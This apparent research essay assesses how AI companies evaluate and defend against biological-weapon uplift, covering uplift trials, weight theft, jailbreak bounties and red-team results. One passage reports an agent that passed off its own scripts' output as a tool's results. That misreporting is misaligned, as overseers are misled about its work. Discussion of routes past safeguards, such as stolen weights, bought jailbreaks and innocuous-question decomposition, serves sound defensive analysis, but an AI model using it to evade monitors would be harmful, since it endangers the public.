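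Google DeepMind's SL2 is close to Anthropic's older ASL-2 standard, which Anthropic described as likely to stop "most opportunistic attackers". So on paper, the security Google DeepMind recommended for a model that could help cause mass casualties was similar to what Anthropic had decided was no longer enough.

In August 2025, Google DeepMind's framework did not commit the company to stopping a cybercrime syndicate. The framework set only a minimum standard, and Google may well have protected its models better than it required. In April 2026, Google DeepMind narrowed this gap by recommending SL2+.

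A reader of OpenAI's account could not reach even that conclusion. OpenAI requires detailed threat models for its security and names several outside standards that its practices follow, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2. Anthropic has certifications or audit reports for both. These general information security standards give customers some assurance that a company manages its security properly, but they don't show which thieves it can keep out.

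The ideas and methods that developers use to build their models are also worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to its study of model weights, deals with these. An employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation, which limits on how fast data leaves a building would not prevent. A biology graduate could do nothing with such knowledge, but a state or a rich company might use it to train its own model without the original developer's safeguards.

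### From a capable thief to a beginner

Anthropic excludes the most capable thieves because they would gain little from its model. Google DeepMind accepts modest security because the people who would gain most are unlikely to be skilled at theft. Both reasons fail if a capable thief passes the model on, so both depend on what a beginner could do with a stolen copy and which thieves would share one.

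If someone obtained a copy of the model's weights, the developer's classifiers and account bans would not apply to it. The copy would still be trained to refuse harmful requests, but Anthropic expects that people could easily remove or bypass such safeguards through fine-tuning, a short period of further training. Anthropic doubts that a model could pass its safety tests if the weights were public.

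Running a stolen copy of one of the largest models takes expensive computers, which the rich group could afford and the graduate in the shop could not. A thief who passed on the weights would therefore help the rich group most, and Google DeepMind's definition may leave that group out. But a thief could also run the model himself and sell access to it, in which case the graduate would need only enough money for a subscription.

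Whether a thief would share a stolen model depends on his motive. An intelligence service that steals a model for its own country's use has good reasons to keep it secret, because sharing it would make the theft easier to discover and give rivals the same advantage. A criminal syndicate wants to sell the model, and a hacktivist may want to publish the weights. Apart from states that arm militant groups, the thieves most likely to pass a model on are therefore among those that Anthropic's standard covers. This is a better defence of Anthropic's list than the one the company gives, although it does not justify leaving out an aggrieved engineer with access to the weights. The same reasoning is a serious problem for SL2, which was not designed to stop a criminal syndicate.

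Someone who steals a model can also improve it. When Anthropic decides whether a model is safely below a threshold, it leaves some margin in case someone steals the model in the following months and uses it to build a version that crosses the threshold. If a developer tests only the model it releases, a thief's version could be more dangerous than the one it tested.

Google DeepMind (2025) calls security a collective-action problem. As a hypothetical example, suppose five developers have equally capable models and each has an independent 2% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is almost 10%. If one company halves its risk, the total falls only to about 9%, whereas it falls to about 5% if all five do.

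## What the tests showed about the attackers described

The harm a stolen or unguarded model could do depends partly on how much it would help a beginner. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each studied this before their 2025 releases, and independent researchers ran larger experiments at about the same time. The results apply to the attacker described in a company's threshold only if the participants resembled that attacker and performed a task the attacker would have to perform.

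Few companies had run trials to measure how much a model helps people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven AI companies, lists only Anthropic as having run one. OpenAI published its own trial the same month.

### An hour with ChatGPT Agent

The contractors who played novices in OpenAI's tests all came from STEM fields other than biology. They clearly match the attacker Anthropic describes and probably the one OpenAI describes. OpenAI had first tried the method on experienced red-teamers with no background in biosafety.

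Participants spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT Agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions. The quizzes covered anthrax and abrin, a plant toxin. Participants could use search engines and other ordinary resources for one quiz and the agent for the other.

| Topic | Average without the agent | Average with the agent | Difference in points (approximate 95% interval) |
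|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 (−3 to +15) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 (−13 to +11) |

OpenAI published the averages and their margins of error, but not the differences in the last column. The margins for those differences are calculated by treating the two groups on each topic as independent and taking the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For abrin, this gives √(4.3² + 7.9²), or about 9 points either side of 5.8. For anthrax, it gives about 12 points. Independence is a reasonable assumption because the group sizes suggest that people who had the agent for one topic worked without it on the other, so each row compares different people.

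Both intervals include zero and a gain of 10 points, so the study was too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none.

In its own analysis, OpenAI tested only whether the benefit was large. It used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and set the threshold at d = 0.6. Based on the published margins, that threshold equals about 13 points on the abrin quiz and 16 on the anthrax quiz. OpenAI found no sign that the effect exceeded it (p = 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax). Values that high suggest that the true effect was below 0.6, but they don't show whether it was zero.

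Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI cites the study as showing that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", and infers that people are unlikely to assemble dangerous knowledge from many harmless-looking answers. The data support only the weaker claim that novices did not gain much in an hour, while OpenAI expects a real attacker to keep asking for weeks or months.

The participants also used a pre-release version of the product with safeguards in place, so an average of 37% could mean either that the agent had little useful information to give or that the safeguards blocked useful answers. A threshold is about how much a model could help a beginner if it answered freely. The study therefore offers some reassurance about the safeguarded product, but it can't show whether ChatGPT Agent had reached the High level.

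### Two days to write a plan

Anthropic's trial, described in the system card for Claude Opus 4, gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists at Deloitte graded the plans on how well they dealt with the key steps.

The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculates uplift by dividing each model group's average by the internet group's, which gives 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. The uplift for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53× when Deloitte applied the updated grading scheme to it.

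Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5× or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8×, but Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was sensible with groups this small. The averages for the internet and Opus 4 groups each had a margin of 13 points, and if the internet group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 3.15×, above the threshold.

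However, with the internet group scoring 25%, the trial could have cleared Opus 4 or left its status in doubt, but it could not have put the model over the upper line. Even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4×. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but if that means the difference between the two scores, the highest possible result was 0.75.

Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, so a score of 63% did not mean that a plan would have worked. Anthropic recruited the participants through two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor. It calls them novices but does not say what they had studied, so it is hard to tell how closely they matched the graduate described in its threshold.

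The two studies don't show that Claude was the more dangerous model, even though Anthropic measured a gain of 38 points and OpenAI measured about +6 and −1. Anthropic's participants had a model without safeguards, two days and one large task, while OpenAI's had a model with safeguards, an hour and a list of questions. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap.

Opus 4 helped people far more than Sonnet 3.7 did in the planning trial, but it scored slightly lower on another of Anthropic's tests. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic compared its models' answers with those of people who had STEM degrees, degrees in a relevant field, or doctorates in it. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 questions, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well short of the 27 that would have worried the company. Anthropic considered the grading unreliable, which may explain the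 mismatch. A model's knowledge may also be a poor guide to how much it can help a beginner.

### Philosophy graduates and a virology test

The data company Scale AI and SecureBio, which also writes tests for AI developers, ran a larger study without lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices a range of mid-2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered written questions over two months, with models for some and without them for others. Another 47, who had STEM backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computing tasks.

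In Zhang and colleagues' study, accuracy was about 5% for novices without models and a little over 17% for novices with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

| Test (share of questions fully correct) | Novices with internet only | Novices with models | Experts without AI |
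|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

The ten people who took the written tests had less scientific training than any of the companies' thresholds requires, yet with a model they outscored specialists on the virology tests. Experts still scored higher on a third test, in molecular biology. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time.

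On most of the tests, the best model alone scored higher than novices who had a choice of models. In molecular biology, models alone answered 49% of the questions correctly, and novices with models answered 25%. Even with a model's help, novices who reported being completely sure of an answer were right only about 45% of the time, so someone who acted on those answers in a laboratory would often make mistakes without realizing it.

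Models gave no measurable advantage on one long virology design task, on which the group without them averaged 58% and the group with them 53%. All the participants had already received the key scientific paper, so part of a model's value to a beginner may lie in finding the right source. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading much into this result, because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

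### Specialists who imagined the attacker

Companies also asked people with more knowledge than the attacker to estimate how much a model would help him. Google DeepMind relied on this method most. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through scenarios with Deep Think, and the company then asked them how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model and how much time he would save. They expected the model to help substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process, and the company based its alert largely on their judgement.

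Google DeepMind's study was the only company study designed around an attacker with few resources, but no such person took part. The experts disagreed about how likely such an attacker was to succeed without the model. This matters because tripling a 1 in 100 chance adds far more risk than tripling a 1 in 100,000 chance. Google DeepMind did not publish the individual estimates, so outsiders can't tell how much they differed.

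OpenAI's seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT Agent without safeguards. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. The agent was close to an expert at explaining procedures and diagnosing problems, and the specialists thought it could reduce days of research to minutes. It was less reliable at carrying out tasks itself. The specialists expected graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience to benefit most, and thought an undergraduate who knew some biology would still lack practical skill and critical judgement.

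Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned Claude Opus 4 over three days and reported a substantially higher risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. They also found critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Anthropic had one specialist spend two days on the harder question of whether the model could help experts design new weapons. The specialist found that the model gave some help in at least one place, but saw no overall improvement over Sonnet 3.7.

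The specialists at both companies found a model strong in some areas and unreliable in others, but their judgements are weaker evidence of how often a beginner would notice the errors.

SecureBio compared ChatGPT Agent with o3 to find out what was new about the agent. On 15 virology questions that o3 usually got wrong, the agent did no better. On ten questions that depended on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio concluded that being able to find and combine sources gave the agent some new capabilities that a malicious user would value. But in another test, the agent failed to install a biological design tool, wrote its own replacement scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. A beginner would have little reason to suspect this, though a trained user might catch it.

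SecureBio found no such step forward in GPT-5. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports that the reasoning model scored 41.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 42.0% for o3 and 22.6% for human experts. OpenAI had released o3 without treating it as High. These results fit OpenAI's explanation that it applied the High label to GPT-5 mainly to be ready for later models.

Tests of helpful-only models, which are meant to measure the most that an attacker could extract, may understate the danger, because removing a model's refusals can apparently also remove some of its ability. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the version of GPT-5's reasoning model without refusal training scored 42.9%, while the ordinary version scored 53.7% and rarely refused. Anthropic likewise found that the final version of its models did better on one virology task than the helpful-only versions it had tested.

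### Eight weeks in a laboratory

From June to August 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a trial that, unlike these studies, had participants do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. One of the trial's organisers explained the reason for it in a post on METR's website (2026): o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work.

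The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The models' safety classifiers were off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training, but no lessons, written procedures or help from staff, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

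The researchers used five tasks as a proxy for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They treated three as the core: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people who had access to AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who did not (6.6%).

That is a difference of one person, which is weak evidence either way. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut participants' chances by three-quarters or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

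The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit:

| Measure | Internet only | With models | Statistical support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | p = 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, participants who attended regularly | 62.5% | 79.7% | p = 0.025 |
| Success on a typical task, all tasks pooled | Reference group | 1.4 times as likely | 95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

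People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They decided on the pooled estimate after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but so many small differences in one direction are hard to attribute entirely to chance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, calls this a positive trend that falls short of statistical significance.

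### How close the volunteers came to the attackers

Four-fifths of the participants in the laboratory trial were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, about a third from other STEM fields, and the rest from the humanities or elsewhere. Most would roughly fit the educational background that Anthropic and OpenAI describe, though many had not yet finished a degree.

The trial's participants were closest in resources to the well-funded beginner in Anthropic's assumptions, because someone else had bought the equipment and supplies. The trial provides much less evidence about Google DeepMind's low-resourced actor, who would have to obtain them himself. Hong and colleagues deliberately excluded that work. They also simplified some tasks and separated steps that an attacker would have to combine.

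However, the participants had far less time than Anthropic's attacker. Their sessions totaled 156 hours, about four working weeks, while Anthropic assumes up to a year. They also worked alone for hourly pay, with a bonus for finishing, and 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. OpenAI's specialists worried most about a resourceful novice who persists, and a paid volunteer in a summer study is probably a weaker version of that person.

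Many participants also made limited use of the models. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, people seem to have got less help from the models than the models could provide. A patient attacker might learn to use them better than these volunteers did in eight weeks.

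The trial can't settle Chan and colleagues' suggestion that people with intermediate training gain most, because Hong and colleagues admitted only people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory work. Among these participants, they found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much the models helped with growing cells.

### From written answers to laboratory work

Critics of the companies' tests argue that answering questions about biology reveals little about whether someone can do biology in practice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, pointed out that models had quickly outscored human experts on most of the published multiple-choice tests. A test that every new model passes can't separate a dangerous model from a safe one. Epoch also suggested that one widely used set of questions was designed to help remove hazardous information from models, not to measure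 practical laboratory knowledge.

Hong and colleagues add that experts write the questions in technical language. A novice might never think to ask them and might not recognise a wrong answer.

Google DeepMind treats a model that cannot answer its multiple-choice questions as less likely to help cause severe harm, but accepts that a model that can answer them may still be of little use to an attacker. This makes the questions a sound way to clear weak models. By mid-2025 the leading models were no longer weak, so a high score mainly showed that the companies needed another kind of evidence.

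OpenAI wrote harder questions for a test called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates supplied 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that are not available online, and introduced realistic mistakes for the model to find. GPT-5's reasoning model did best, one percentage point ahead of o3. But results on such tests vary a good deal, and one alone can mislead about how models compare with laboratory scientists. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, all the models OpenAI tested scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for experts with doctorates. On open-ended questions about faults in published procedures, they all scored below the median expert's 42%.

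In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic largely accepts the criticism. It agrees that quiz scores alone are not enough, and offers its planning trial as evidence from real people. It also describes a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people carried out basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people think.

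A pilot in which everyone does well can't show whether a model helps, and eight people are too few to establish much about tacit knowledge. Anthropic recognised this and was already helping to sponsor a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, which also helped fund the Active Site trial.

The critics were right that models' excellent test scores did not translate into many more successful novices in the larger trial. Forecasters had wrongly expected models to help more, predicting success rates of 12% without them and 27% with them. But the trial also partly supported Anthropic's hint about tacit knowledge. Experts had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, because a mentor usually teaches sterile technique and how to judge cells' health by eye. More than half of the participants without AI grew cells successfully.

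Assembling DNA was much harder, partly because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with access to the models first requested materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found frequent incorrect advice and concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing that held the novices back.

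The trial is less reassuring if bad advice from the chatbots caused many of the failures. Part of the barrier would then have been a weakness of mid-2025 models, which developers have been working to remove ever since. If poor manual skill had caused most of the failures, a better chatbot might not have helped much, and the findings about beginners would probably hold for later models too.

Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest kind of biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience is a poor safeguard. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists. The results for growing cells fit their view. The completion rate of about 6% for all the core tasks fits it less well, although that was after only 156 hours.

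### What is known about late-2026 models

The studies of mid-2025 models found that novices benefited greatly from unguarded models when answering questions or writing plans, while novices at a laboratory bench benefited modestly at most. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. That result is now more than a year old, and since then models have improved a great deal and many people have become better at using them.

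Most of the evidence about newer models concerns the quality of their answers. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice about the kind of work in the trial, and correctly chose DNA fragments and an assembly method that a mid-2025 model had got wrong. This removes one known cause of failure, but we don't know how many more novices would succeed, because they would still have to carry out the advice.

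Anthropic stopped running human trials on its most capable models for a time, but it later ran one on virology for Claude Mythos Preview, again on paper. *Section 2*, a summary of the company's evaluations, reports that the control group scored 0.27 on average and a group with Mythos Preview scored 0.68. People who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used Claude Opus 4.6.

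The ratio of those scores is about 2.5, almost exactly what Anthropic had found for Opus 4 a year earlier. The two trials used different tasks, so the similar ratios don't show that models had stopped improving. The scores also may not describe a graduate with basic training, because Anthropic listed a virology uplift trial in an earlier system card under ASL-4, which concerns more capable attackers. The fall in critical failures is more informative, because one such failure could be enough to ruin a plan. Participants still averaged 4.3 critical failures, so the average plan would still have failed.

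OpenAI has added tests that bear more on its Critical threshold, under which a model might do the skilled work itself, than on how much a novice would gain. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments and another in which it does as much of a simulated laboratory project as it can on its own.

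Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would be the most direct way to find out whether they now help more with lab work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what the results of such a repeat might mean. They associated a fivefold uplift with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused disease outbreak. That uplift is well above the 2.6-fold that Hong and colleagues gave as the likely upper limit for mid-2025 models.

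Another trial with beginners would leave out the kind of people who appear in the few public cases of misuse. The five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 all involved scientists (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Zhang and colleagues tested experts only without AI, to set a standard for the novices to beat, and the Active Site trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. In 2025, the companies relied largely on specialists' impressions to assess how much their models would help trained scientists.

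## Whether attackers need weeks of help and a reusable jailbreak

The companies' safeguards depend on both how much a model helps an attacker and how long he needs it. In 2025 all three expected him to need it for a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote of weeks or months. Google DeepMind described making a CBRN weapon as a long process in which substantial progress "would require many interactions", but did not name a period.

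An attacker who has to keep coming back is easier to stop than one who needs a single answer. A jailbreak that works on one question may fail on the next, so he needs a universal one. Each question also gives the company another chance to notice him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring has an independent 5% chance of catching each harmful question. Someone who asks one question has a 95% chance of escaping notice, while someone who asks sixty has a chance of just under 5% (0.95^60).

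The companies designed their defences with this kind of attacker in mind. OpenAI called the prevention of universal jailbreaks its "core area of focus" and added bans for users who keep trying. Google DeepMind expected its filters and usage limits to make a sustained attempt easier to detect. Anthropic pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks and pays more for better ones.

The universal jailbreaks that most concern Anthropic are those that leave the answers nearly as accurate and detailed as those of a model without safeguards. A jailbreak that gets a reply to every question but makes the replies vague or wrong may be of little use to someone planning an experiment.

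### Seven ways to get help

In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic listed seven ways in which an attacker might get prolonged help from its models.

| Source of help | Why Anthropic expected it to be rare or unlikely |
|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search | The new classifiers make such jailbreaks hard to create, and Anthropic can repair them quickly |
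| A universal jailbreak that the attacker discovers himself | He would have to find it well before all the other people who are looking |
| A secret jailbreak from someone else, perhaps bought on a black market | The seller would have to keep it from Anthropic, and the purchase could expose the buyer |
| The looser access that vetted customers have | Anthropic vets these customers, monitors their use and looks for leaked access keys |
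| Weights that the attacker steals | Most attackers would find the theft very hard |
| Weights that someone else steals and shares | The thief would also have to spread the model without Anthropic shutting it down |
| Harmless-looking questions whose answers add up to dangerous help | Anthropic designed the classifiers to block this |

Anthropic considered the public jailbreak the most important of the seven. Widely known universal jailbreaks could already defeat the refusals of most AI models, so without the classifiers an attacker could have looked one up.

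An attacker who finds or buys a secret jailbreak has to finish using it before someone else reports it. In May 2025 Anthropic paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and it calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to earn the top payment would make $520 an hour. By February 2026 it had raised the maximum to $45,000. High payments won't tempt someone who wants a weapon, but they should attract people who want money, and one of them might report the same weakness first.

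The looser access for vetted customers has become a bigger concern. In February 2026, one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and a few hundred other people had exemptions. These figures exclude users of a version for the US government, who need security clearances. Anthropic had called misuse of this access unlikely in 2025, and now called it unlikely "though not implausible". It had also begun granting exemptions at large organisations to individual employees who need them, instead of to the whole workforce.

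Harmless-looking questions are probably most useful to a trained scientist, who knows which ones to ask and how to combine the answers. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic acknowledges that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. OpenAI considered a similar risk in 2025 and judged it low because novices had gained little in its hour-long quizzes, but no biologists took them. Anthropic's February 2026 list still includes harmless-looking questions, as well as an eighth entry that the company blacked out.

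### One day in five to ten

Anthropic predicted in 2025 that an effective public jailbreak would be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". The company did not publish a calculation, but the proportion of days depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts. If one appeared every 50 days, attackers would have a working jailbreak on one day in ten if Anthropic took five days to block it, or one day in five if it took ten. Anthropic said that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to fix.

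The estimate implies about 6 to 11 days of access during an eight-week project. This would be a serious problem for the beginner Anthropic has in mind, who needs advice whenever something goes wrong. Suppose he gets stuck thirty times and can't continue until he gets an answer. If he has an independent one-in-ten chance of access each day, he waits nine days on average each time, or 270 in total. If the chance is one in five, he waits four days on average each time, or 120 in total.

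His eight-week project would then take roughly six to eleven months. Anthropic had in mind attackers with weeks or months to spend, so scarce access alone might not stop the most patient ones. Stopping them would also depend on the other protections, including the risk of a ban and the poorer answers that a jailbroken model tends to give.

Someone who needs only one day of help would hardly be hindered. If we again assume that the days are independent, he has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one day of access during the eight weeks. In practice, days of access would probably come in runs, because a jailbreak keeps working until Anthropic blocks it. Some eight-week periods would offer no access and others would offer a week or more without a break, but he could wait for the next run.

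### How much a short period of access is worth

Anthropic was not sure that beginners need weeks of guidance, but its main analysis assumed that they do, and that they want the kind of weapon its classifiers cover. It thought these assumptions were "highly likely to capture the bulk of the risk".

If beginners need less guidance than Anthropic assumed, the classifiers should still help, because they are meant to block every dangerous answer, including the first. Before the release, Anthropic tested them on about 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, and they blocked the prompt or the model's answer 99.7% of the time. Anthropic admitted it was harder to be sure of its protection if beginners need less help. An attacker pursuing a different weapon might never trigger the classifiers, which left only the model's own refusals. By February 2026 Anthropic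 was describing the range of topics it blocks as "quite broad".

Anthropic's planning trial suggests that brief access can be valuable. Two days with Claude Opus 4 without safeguards, much less than the 6 to 11 days in the example, greatly improved people's plans. But the plans still contained critical failures, so the people who wrote them would probably have needed more help later. A jailbroken model may also be less useful than one without safeguards.

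Anthropic ran another trial to test how much a jailbreak weakens the model. Twenty-four people with STEM backgrounds but no biology experience spent up to 16 hours planning how to acquire a virus. A third had only internet search, a third had an unguarded model, and a third had a guarded model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though the jailbreak group had an extra day. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two.

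This is the most direct published test of beginners using an expert's jailbreak, and the result supports Anthropic's view that jailbreaks often damage the model's answers. However, each group had only eight people, and Anthropic gave the jailbreak group the extra day because it had technical trouble at the start. Anthropic warned against assuming that all jailbreaks would do as badly.

### What skilled testers achieved

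The companies' thresholds mostly concern attackers who are beginners, but many of the people who tested the safeguards had doctorates or long experience of breaking AI models. This mismatch is deliberate, because a beginner who probably couldn't create a universal jailbreak could still copy one that a skilled person had published. That person might have no interest in weapons and only want to show off. The safeguards therefore have to withstand the most skilled people who might publish a jailbreak, even if no one that skilled wants to make a weapon.

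Google DeepMind tested its safeguards against universal jailbreaks but did not say how many its testers found. Anthropic and OpenAI published counts, including results from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

| Safeguards tested | Testers and effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early classifiers | 405 invited testers, more than 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak as detailed as an unguarded model |
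| Anthropic, later classifiers for chemical weapons | 339 people who got past the first question in a public challenge | Four answered all eight questions, each in an estimated 33 hours or more |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | 16 testers with relevant doctorates | 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds |
| OpenAI, early versions of ChatGPT Agent | UK AISI, over four rounds | Seven universal attacks, all repaired |
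| OpenAI, GPT-5 through the API | 19 testers with biology doctorates, about 380 hours | 46 reports, of which OpenAI judged three practically useful for a weapon |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 on a public testing platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 successes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | UK AISI | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which got past every safeguard |

The counts cannot show which company had better safeguards, because the testers attempted different tasks under different rules. Anthropic's public challenge is also weak evidence about the classifiers it released in May 2025, which were smaller, covered biology instead of chemistry, and had to let more harmless questions through. These differences may have made the released classifiers easier to defeat.

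The details of the challenge are more encouraging. The four people who succeeded spent 50 hours on average, and after answering seven questions they needed at least three more hours for the last question. They also had a grader's feedback on how well they were doing, which a real attacker would lack. On seven of the eight questions, answers from jailbroken models contained less of the expected detail than answers from unguarded ones, probably in part because people moved on as soon as an answer passed.

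On the public platform run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, just under 1% of attempts against GPT-5 succeeded. At that rate, someone who made a hundred independent attempts would have a better than 60% chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate therefore offers little protection unless OpenAI also limits the number of attempts. In this test the safeguards blocked participants about once every four messages, which should make a persistent user easy to spot.

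OpenAI also examined 60 of the successful examples. It concluded that its monitor, the reasoning model that checks answers before users see them, would have blocked 58, and that the other two had been wrongly graded as successes. It expected the monitor to block the three useful reports from the biology testers too. So OpenAI's case relies heavily on one component, which had missed about 16% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test.

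The research organisation FAR.AI raised this concern about ChatGPT Agent after 40 hours of testing. According to OpenAI, FAR.AI warned that monitoring could be "a potential single point of failure", but found the agent more resilient than other models it had tested in a comparable way. In a further 80 hours with GPT-5, FAR.AI found one possible way to get past the monitor, but using it made the model's answers much worse.

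UK AISI found the more worrying weakness, a jailbreak that evaded all of GPT-5's safeguards. OpenAI was still fixing it when it published the system card. OpenAI pointed out that UK AISI had seen confidential information about the safeguards, and that anyone who developed the jailbreak on the public product would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account. But a beginner who copied the finished jailbreak could skip most of the failed attempts that trigger those warnings, so OpenAI's reply is strongest if it fixes the weakness before anyone publishes the jailbreak.

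### One assumption behind three systems

If attackers turn out to need only a few answers, all three companies' defences will be less effective. A usage limit does little to stop someone who asks five questions. A ban may come after he has what he wants, and fixing the jailbreak can't take back an answer he has already saved.

Progress in AI could make this more likely. Two virologists from SecureBio, who spent about ten hours testing ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI, found it better than earlier models at handling complex, multi-part requests in a single exchange. If a model can do in one exchange what used to take ten, an attacker gets the help he needs sooner and the company has fewer chances to notice him. Laboratory work would still take weeks, but he might not need the model throughout.

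It is less obvious that sharing the assumption makes the public less safe, because an attacker needs only one weak model. If the three companies had instead relied on different assumptions, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 27%, compared with 10% for a single shared assumption.

Because the companies share this assumption, none is well prepared for an attacker who doesn't fit it. They could also be slow to discover their mistake, because someone who asks only a few questions leaves little evidence. Anthropic promised to watch for changes in how long an attacker would need access. In February 2026 it repeated the assumption and said it still had no confident view on whether a shorter period might be enough.

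The companies can reply that they don't rely on persistence alone. Their filters check every answer, and their monitoring and bans can stop someone who gets past the filters. They can also repair a weakness soon after learning of it. Anthropic tested rapid repair by training its classifiers on variations of known jailbreaks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. A new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to create and one or two hours to evaluate, though releasing it could take days. On one set of biology questions, the share of innocent questions blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

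These replies are convincing for an attacker who needs weeks of help, because rapid repair shortens each period of access and the companies have time to find him through monitoring. If an attacker needs only one good answer, stopping him depends almost entirely on whether the filters catch it, so the companies' confidence in their filters matters more than their plans for dealing with repeat offenders.

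### How the safeguards held up

The first evidence from 2026 was more encouraging than Anthropic had predicted. In February, Anthropic reported that it knew of no public universal jailbreak for its upgraded classifiers since their launch in May 2025, although more than 100 people a month had been trying to find one for its bounty programme. The firms it hired to search private forums had found none either, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether none existed or the firms had failed to get into the right forums.

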